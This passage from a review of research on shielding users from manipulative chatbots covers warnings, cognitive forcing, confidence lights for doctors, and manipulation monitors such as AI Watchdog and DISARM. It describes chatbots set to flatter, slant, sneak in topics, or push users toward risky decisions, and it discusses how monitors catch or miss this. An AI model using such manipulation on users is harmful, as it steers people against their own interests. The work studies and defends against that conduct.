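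The odds that a person gave in were 42 percent lower among those who had played the game, but the share of people giving in falls by less than the odds do. Of those who had watched the video and then met the chatbot whose only goal was to get money, 32.4 percent gave in, which is odds of 0.48. Odds 42 percent lower would be about 0.28, or 22 percent of people. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the estimated reduction in the odds ranges from 1 to 66 percent, so the game may help a lot or hardly at all.

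It isn't clear why the game helped. Players afterwards rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for people who had watched the video, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust can't explain the result either, because it fell by similar amounts in both groups. A self-rated score may be a poor measure of what the game taught. Or the game may have worked partly by making people more alert, since playing it takes more effort than watching an 11-minute video. Fan and colleagues suggest comparing the game with an activity more like it.

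More people resisted each of the three chatbots after the game, including the one raising money for charity, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible drawback. A few results hint at a more selective effect. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity chatbot than the comparison group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages exclude everyone who refused, so the players and non-players who paid may differ in other ways. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and more persuasive than the comparison group did, but were, if anything, less likely to choose the hotel it promoted.

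The game follows a principle that *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* also recommends for AI courses: students should experience an AI system's failures, not just hear about them. The paper presents this principle as untested, and the LLMimic experiment doesn't test it either, because no participants read the game's content as plain text for comparison.

### Discrediting the source or correcting the message

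Before their experiments on deepfake witnesses, some of the same researchers tested whether lowering people's trust in AI would protect them from a misleading article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most read a one-sided article, largely written by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The rest read something harmless. Everyone then said how far they agreed with statements such as that lower taxes on high earners would benefit all of society.

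In the first experiment, one group first read a passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and can produce falsehoods. Their general trust in AI-generated information fell, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the passage (p = 0.60). After the article, another group saw ChatGPT's usual notice that it can make mistakes, which had no detectable effect on their trust or on how much the article influenced them.

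The second experiment used an article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer passage warning that AI can fabricate evidence and that people with a hidden agenda can exploit this. Trust fell again, and the article's influence fell somewhat, though not significantly (p = 0.07). A short correction after the article significantly reduced its influence (p = 0.008). It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of the theory. People who received both the passage and the correction answered much like people who had never read the article.

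The results don't show that correcting works and discrediting doesn't, because the two didn't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.41). With only about 100 people in each group, the second experiment could easily miss a small benefit. The correction also had two advantages: it addressed the article people had just read, and it supplied counter-arguments they could use in their answers a minute or so later. Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers of the discrediting passage had become suspicious of AI but didn't know enough about economics to find the flaws in what they read.

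This is a poor outcome for ordinary users. Someone whose trust in AI falls may use it less or doubt its good answers, while a bad answer still influences them.

### Where warnings have failed

Warnings helped people who were arguing with a chatbot. They didn't stop people's opinions from shifting when they wrote with a biased autocomplete, and they made no significant difference in the e-book shop. These are the main results:

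| Study | Activity | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Political argument with a chatbot | AI may have motives and give one side | About half as much persuasion |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argument about an economic belief | AI leans towards the other party | 23 to 28 percent less persuasion |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same | AI may be biased despite its designers' efforts | No detectable effect |
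| Spearing and colleagues | Reading an article | AI can be biased and invent things | No significant effect |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing with autocomplete | The assistant is biased (accounts of the wording differ) | No reduction |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choosing a book | The chatbot promotes products, with labels | 5.7 points fewer sponsored choices, not significant |

The shop result may be less of an exception than it looks. The warning and labels there removed about 17 percent of the persuasive chatbot's effect on sponsored choices, with a margin of error that extends up to 44 percent. That range easily includes an effect as large as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found, but it also includes no effect.

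The most promising explanation for the rest is that a warning works when people can see that they are being argued with and have an opinion to defend. Orchinik and Rand's participants stated an opinion and then watched the chatbot attack it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did too, and the transcripts show them pushing back. Autocomplete offers the next few words of the writer's own sentence, which doesn't look like an attack on anything. Spearing and colleagues chose trickle-down economics because people seldom hold firm views on it. A customer who has never heard of either novel has no opinion to defend, and learning that the shop wants to sell one of them is no reason to think the other is better.

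Older research gives this some support. In Wood and Quinn's review, warnings had no clear effect on people's opinions if they named a topic but no position, or if they were about messages that people already agreed with. Both results come from a handful of studies that measured opinions before the message arrived. If the second result applies to chatbots, a warning will do little about flattery, because the user doesn't see an opponent.

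People may also persuade themselves as they write. Writing with the autocomplete's suggestions changed opinions more than reading its arguments as a list did, and it is hard for people to object to a sentence they have just typed. Writing an essay also takes attention, and in the older studies distraction eliminated the effect of warnings. But people who accepted none of the suggested words changed their opinions too. They can't have been defending sentences that the assistant wrote, though they may have been distracted, because they still read the suggestions while deciding what to write.

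Low stakes could explain the result in the shop, where most people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, but they don't explain the autocomplete findings well. The death penalty was a topic in both the autocomplete research and Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, and it affects hardly any participant personally. Judging by the older studies, a warning on that topic should have had little effect in either setting. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that their warning's effect varied between topics, which suggests that people will defend a political opinion even when nothing in their lives depends on it.

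The wording clearly matters in at least one case, because DiGiuseppe and Robison tried different messages in the same kind of conversation. Their even-handed notice about possible bias probably didn't fail by chance, since the margin of error allows for a reduction in persuasion of at most about 17 percent. Orchinik and Rand's warning also named no party or direction, yet it worked. Unlike the notice, it told people that the chatbot might be trying to persuade them and might leave things out. A notice about mistakes or unintended bias prompts people to look for errors, and a one-sided argument may not contain any.

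Wording can't explain everything, though. The shop told its customers plainly that the chatbot would promote some products, and Spearing and colleagues' longer passage described people who use AI to deceive. The studies also differ in topics, models and measures, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving Orchinik and Rand's warning to people who write with a biased autocomplete, and having half of them state their opinion just before they start.

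## Alerts, pauses and other aids at the moment of decision

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think or commit to an answer before they can accept advice, such as having them state their own view before an assistant offers one. It happens at the moment of decision, whereas a warning given before a conversation helps only if the user remembers it when deciding. Explanations, confidence ratings and alerts from software that monitors a chatbot can also appear at that moment. Several of these aids have reduced the influence of bad advice in experiments, but few of the experiments show how the aids affect the influence of good advice.

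### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing by showing 199 Americans photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few.

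One forcing design showed the AI's suggestion only if the participant clicked a button. Another made participants answer first and then let them change their answer, and a third made them wait 30 seconds. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that showed the suggestion straight away, along with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to replace:

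| Questions | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time with explanations and 48 percent with cognitive forcing. Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions, but it made no significant difference across all the questions.

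The table suggests why. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy on the rest was roughly

explanations: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72 percent

cognitive forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67 percent

Forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. On these figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but people who think for themselves will sometimes reject a right answer.

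Participants tended to handle wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop the designs that protected them best.

Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy such effort more. Among the rest, the rise from 3 to 6 percent wasn't significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points), so the evidence for unequal benefits is weak.

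Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. The difficulty of the judgement may also have mattered. Looking at a photograph of a meal for another 30 seconds may help someone notice the potatoes, but spending that time on a patient's file may not show them whether the patient will become violent.

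### When an explanation is worth checking

The explanations in the meal experiment didn't help participants much in recognising the AI's mistakes, although many designers had expected explanations to do this. The reason may be that the estimates of carbohydrates and flavour described the suggested replacements, not the ingredient that the AI had missed. To find the mistake, a participant had to compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, which is not much easier than solving the problem alone.

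Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer easier than working it out alone. Their five studies, with 731 people in total, support this. On harder tasks, people given explanations used them and followed wrong answers less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. People relied on wrong answers more when the explanations were harder to understand, and less when correct answers earned a bonus. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

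In a simplified version of this trade-off, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > E

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and E is the cost of the effort. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether their lease allows subletting. They think there is a 5 percent chance that the answer is wrong, and a mistake would cost them £400. A check is then worth 0.05 × £400 = £20 to them. Reading a 40-page lease may cost them more than £20 worth of time, but reading one clause that the chatbot quotes costs almost nothing. The quotation is therefore more useful for checking than a long paragraph about how subletting clauses usually work.

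The tenant will check too little if they underestimate p, as people tend to do when they miss most of a chatbot's errors.

Explanations can also do harm by making people more likely to accept recommendations, including incorrect ones, according to research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. They also describe a study by Danry and colleagues in which an AI system presented its assessment of an argument as a question. People judged the arguments better with the questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. Like cognitive forcing, a question leaves some of the reasoning to the user.

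Explanations help less against slant than against errors, because a reader shown one clause can't tell from it that the chatbot left out another. And if a chatbot has a hidden aim, its explanation may serve the same aim as its advice.

### A traffic light for doctors

Another way to make checking easier is to tell people which advice most needs it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. The study follows the earlier trial in Pakistan in which planted errors misled similar physicians. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

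Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, and a number and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light depended on the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 in the recommendation. It was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green if it was 100 percent.

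Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the cues. Physicians who had seen them scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is a useful gain for something that takes a few seconds to read, although the true benefit could be very small.

The score averages all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues helped physicians tell bad recommendations from good ones. ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors in half the cases, so physicians could have scored higher just by trusting it less throughout, which might do more harm than good where errors are rare. The trial also tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the general accuracy figure contributed, if anything.

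The light may also have been more accurate in the trial than it would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, and a language model may easily spot a mistake that it wouldn't have made. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for similar models to recognise, and GPT-5.1 both generated the advice and served as one of its three judges.

### A dog that barks at manipulation

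Other models can help check whether medical advice is correct, but detecting manipulation requires judging a reply's purpose. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog to make that judgement during a conversation. A cartoon dog beside the chat window barks when a language model classifies the chatbot's latest reply as a dark pattern, a move that steers users against their own interests. The alert names the suspected pattern and includes a question for the user about the reply, but no advice on what to decide.

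The 150 participants, whose trip planning and presentations came up earlier in connection with trust, each received 28 replies from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Ten of these had instructions to use one of five dark patterns:

| Pattern | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Complimented the user, then made a suggestion |
| Brand bias | Described one option warmly and the other in a single plain sentence |
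| Anthropomorphism | Claimed a human memory or sensation, such as the smell of bread |
| Sneaking | Brought in a topic the user hadn't raised as if it followed naturally |
| Harmful advice | Encouraged overeating on holiday or sharing clients' names in a presentation |

After each of these replies, participants chose between two named options or decided whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion. In one case, the chatbot praised a Paris hotel that cost more than a nearby alternative and had lower ratings on Google. Participants could follow links to check the prices and ratings. They could also flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern.

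The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no aid. Two read a briefing about the five patterns before the conversation, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two had no briefing but received alerts during the conversation. One could dismiss each alert, while the other had to type a reply to it before continuing.

| Aid | Manipulative replies flagged | Steered choices that followed the chatbot | Difference in choices from no aid |
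|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% | |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% | Not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% | Not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% | Significant (p = 0.004) |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% | Not significant (p = 0.15) |

The dismissible alerts reduced compliance by 18 percentage points. Half of the people without an aid (about 15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent (about 4) of those with these alerts.

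Across all five groups, 80 percent of participants flagged no manipulative replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. But people with alerts had little reason to flag a reply that the dog had just barked at, so their low flagging rates are weak evidence of what they noticed. Participants' later ratings of how present dark patterns had been are better evidence. People with dismissible alerts gave an average of 3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for people with no aid, and the difference wasn't significant. The alerts at least didn't leave people with a stronger impression that the chatbot had manipulated them.

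The researchers had expected the compulsory written replies to work best. They suggest that writing may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, though they didn't measure attention. The written replies may also have done no harm, since the two groups with alerts didn't differ significantly in compliance (p = 0.19). The groups, with 30 people in each, were too small to rank the four aids. The briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, a reduction that might well have been significant in a larger study.

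Friction may still be useful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which people were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when a computer security warning briefly blocked a risky action than when no such warning appeared. A block before installing unknown software appears once, whereas the participants who had to write replies were interrupted every few messages.

How often people followed the chatbot differed considerably across the five patterns. Participants followed 77.0 percent of suggestions that came after flattery but flagged only 4.0 percent of the flattering replies. They flagged claims of human experience most often, at 14.0 percent, but still followed 73.3 percent of the suggestions in those cases. They flagged harmful advice and sneaking least often, at 2.0 percent each.

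The figure for flattery doesn't show that flattery was the most effective tactic. The chatbot complimented participants and then made a suggestion, but nobody received the same suggestion without the compliment, so participants may have followed it because it was good. Brand bias had the lowest compliance, at 29.3 percent, and was the only pattern where participants chose between two named options. That fits the theory that people check more when checking is easy.

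Compliance also counts only the choices participants made after replies in which the AI had been instructed to manipulate them. They also made choices after ordinary replies, but the paper doesn't compare those between groups. People with alerts may have become better at rejecting bad suggestions or more inclined to reject suggestions in general. The trip and the presentation were imaginary, so following a bad suggestion had no real consequences for participants.

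### Labels that name the tactic and the aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that shows users both the type of manipulation and the chatbot's aim. They tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot, a version of Google's Gemini, had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing the user towards risky financial decisions. It reused the design of the harmful chatbots in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, and the researchers chose the eight topics on which those chatbots had changed beliefs the most.

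About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used the interface, called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small labels marked manipulative replies as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its possible effect on them and its possible aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

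This arrangement is based on interviews with 12 people who tried an early version. They hardly used a panel that always showed every tactic and aim, because it contained too much information. They preferred short labels attached to the text, with details on request.

People's agreement with the belief the chatbot was promoting rose by an average of 15.30 points out of 100 without the labels and 3.30 points with them, a 78 percent smaller increase. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a range of 7.9 to 16.3. This effect is large compared with those of most warnings researchers have tested.

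Some of the 15.30 points may be the ordinary drift towards milder answers also seen in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, because the software offered participants topics on which they had reported low belief and confidence. The drift should be similar in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But it makes 78 percent an inexact measure of how much of the chatbot's influence the labels removed.

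Participants may also have adjusted their answers. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is promoting risky investments may hesitate to admit that such investments now sound more appealing. Naming the chatbot's aim also tells participants which belief the researchers consider harmful.

DISARM combines the notice, the labels, the explanations and the summary, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which helped. The notice alone might account for much of the effect, since a short warning before a conversation roughly halved persuasion in another experiment.

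People with the labels rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and more biased. They were also less willing to act on its advice, though their willingness fell less than their opinion of its ethics and intentions. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 40.5 percent contained no resistance, 28.4 percent disputed what the chatbot had said, and only 4.6 percent challenged its motives. Some people asked it to "Provide citations" or to suggest other options.

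People who sent more messages that didn't resist the chatbot tended to move further towards its position (r = 0.28). Resisting may have protected people, or people who weren't being persuaded may have argued more. Smith and colleagues also worry that labels could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they should leave. Participants in their study had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't leave early.

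### Where the labels came from

DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans and didn't detect manipulation itself. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named any tactic it would use and the aim, and the interface displayed them. Smith and colleagues call this an oracle design. It is a reasonable first step because it let them test whether accurate labels help without building software that could produce them. But users of ordinary chatbots can't see such a plan, and many chatbots that flatter or steer people have no explicit plan to do so.

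The researchers also tried to produce labels from the text alone. Two of them labelled the tactics and aims in 100 replies, then had a language model do the same. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49 between the two researchers and 0.01 to 0.11 between the model and the researchers, so they gave up on the model. Software has no clear standard to learn from when two people who study manipulation agree so little about it.

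AI Watchdog's classifier did much better, matching the script on about 80 percent of replies. Its task was easier because the chatbot's instructions produced rather obvious manipulation, such as a claim to remember the smell of bread. Two researchers who judged a sample of those replies agreed well on which contained a dark pattern (kappa of 0.78). Smith and colleagues, by contrast, had made their chatbot subtler after interviewees saw through the first version. Monitors are therefore likely to do worst with subtle manipulation, which people most need help noticing.

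Both groups in Smith and colleagues' experiment talked to the same manipulative chatbot, and the labels described its own plans. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when DISARM labels a chatbot manipulative even though its advice is sound. Such a label might well work anyway, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's opposite messages to Republicans and Democrats about the same chatbot did. Testing correct and incorrect labels on both honest and manipulative chatbots would show whether the labels improve people's judgement or just lower their trust.

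### How often an alert would be right

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that a monitor catches 80 percent of these but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 are manipulative, and the monitor catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 ordinary replies. The share of its alerts that are right is

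40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

More generally, if b is the share of replies that are manipulative, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

b × H / [b × H + (1 − b) × F]

AI Watchdog's own figures can go into the same formula. In the group with dismissible alerts, the classifier missed an average of 1.27 of the 10 replies that the script marked as manipulative and flagged 4.07 of the other 18. That is a hit rate of about 87 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 23 percent. The table shows how often each monitor's alerts would be right if it kept the same rates:

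| Share of replies that are manipulative | Example monitor | AI Watchdog's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (as in the AI Watchdog experiment) | 82% | 68% |
| 20% | 67% | 49% |
| 5% | 30% | 17% |
| 1% | 7% | 4% |

About two thirds of the dog's barks in the experiment were right, but the share could be much lower with an ordinary chatbot. If 5 percent of its replies were manipulative, a conversation of 28 replies would set off about seven alerts, roughly one of them correct. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that some apparent false alarms in the experiment may have been correct, since the chatbot could manipulate without being told to. But when they judged a sample of the replies it gave without such instructions, they found a dark pattern in only about 2 percent, so unprompted manipulation can't explain most of the false alarms.

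Nobody knows what percentage of everyday conversations contain dark patterns, and it surely varies between a homework helper and a sales assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the DarkBench benchmark, in which about half of the test conversations contained dark patterns, but those conversations aren't a sample of everyday use.

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor flag only the most suspicious replies. The Watchdog classifier's rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.9. At that level, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary replies would catch about 33 percent of manipulative ones. If 5 percent of replies were manipulative, nearly two thirds of its alerts would be right, but it would miss about two thirds of the manipulative replies. Users might then take the absence of an alert as a sign that a reply is safe, which is the omission error that people made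 with the cockpit aid.

A false alarm does little harm by itself if the person can dismiss it in a second, so even an alert that is right 30 percent of the time may be worth a glance. A false alarm does more harm if it leads the person to reject good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on live fact-checking in which a monitor's mistakes led people away from accurate content.

False alarms also add to the number of warnings people see, and people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. Psychologists call this habituation. Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, according to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. People also disregard warnings less often when the warnings don't interrupt what they are doing. DISARM limits the problem by interrupting once and then using labels that people can ignore. But both systems' users had only one session of about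 half an hour, and they would probably notice the cartoon dog less after a month.

### Who runs the monitor

The company behind a chatbot is in the best position to label manipulation by the chatbot, because it can see the chatbot's instructions and may be able to see its plans. But it also has the least reason to do so, since a company willing to reveal its chatbot's hidden aim could simply remove that aim. Smith and colleagues suggest that developers use signs of a manipulative plan to stop a reply before the user sees it. This could help with manipulation the company didn't intend, such as flattery a model learned in training.

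An independent monitor doesn't share the company's interests, but it can usually examine only the text of the conversation, and text-based detection failed in the DISARM research. It will therefore tend to miss subtle steering unless the law or an agreement gives it access to the chatbot's instructions. Even the instructions wouldn't reveal a slant the model picked up in training.

A monitor also has to read everything the user and the chatbot write. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Their prototype sent conversations to a computer the researchers ran, but they chose a model that anyone can download so that a future version could run on the user's device. They also warn that a company with access to many people's conversations and responses to alerts could work out who is easiest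 to steer.

The monitor can also steer people. AI Watchdog changed participants' choices without making them report more manipulation, and a dishonest monitor could use similar alerts to turn customers away from a competitor's products. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine the monitor as well as the chatbot. Such an audit would have to include honest conversations, since a monitor that flagged every reply would catch all the manipulative ones, and only honest replies would reveal its false alarms.
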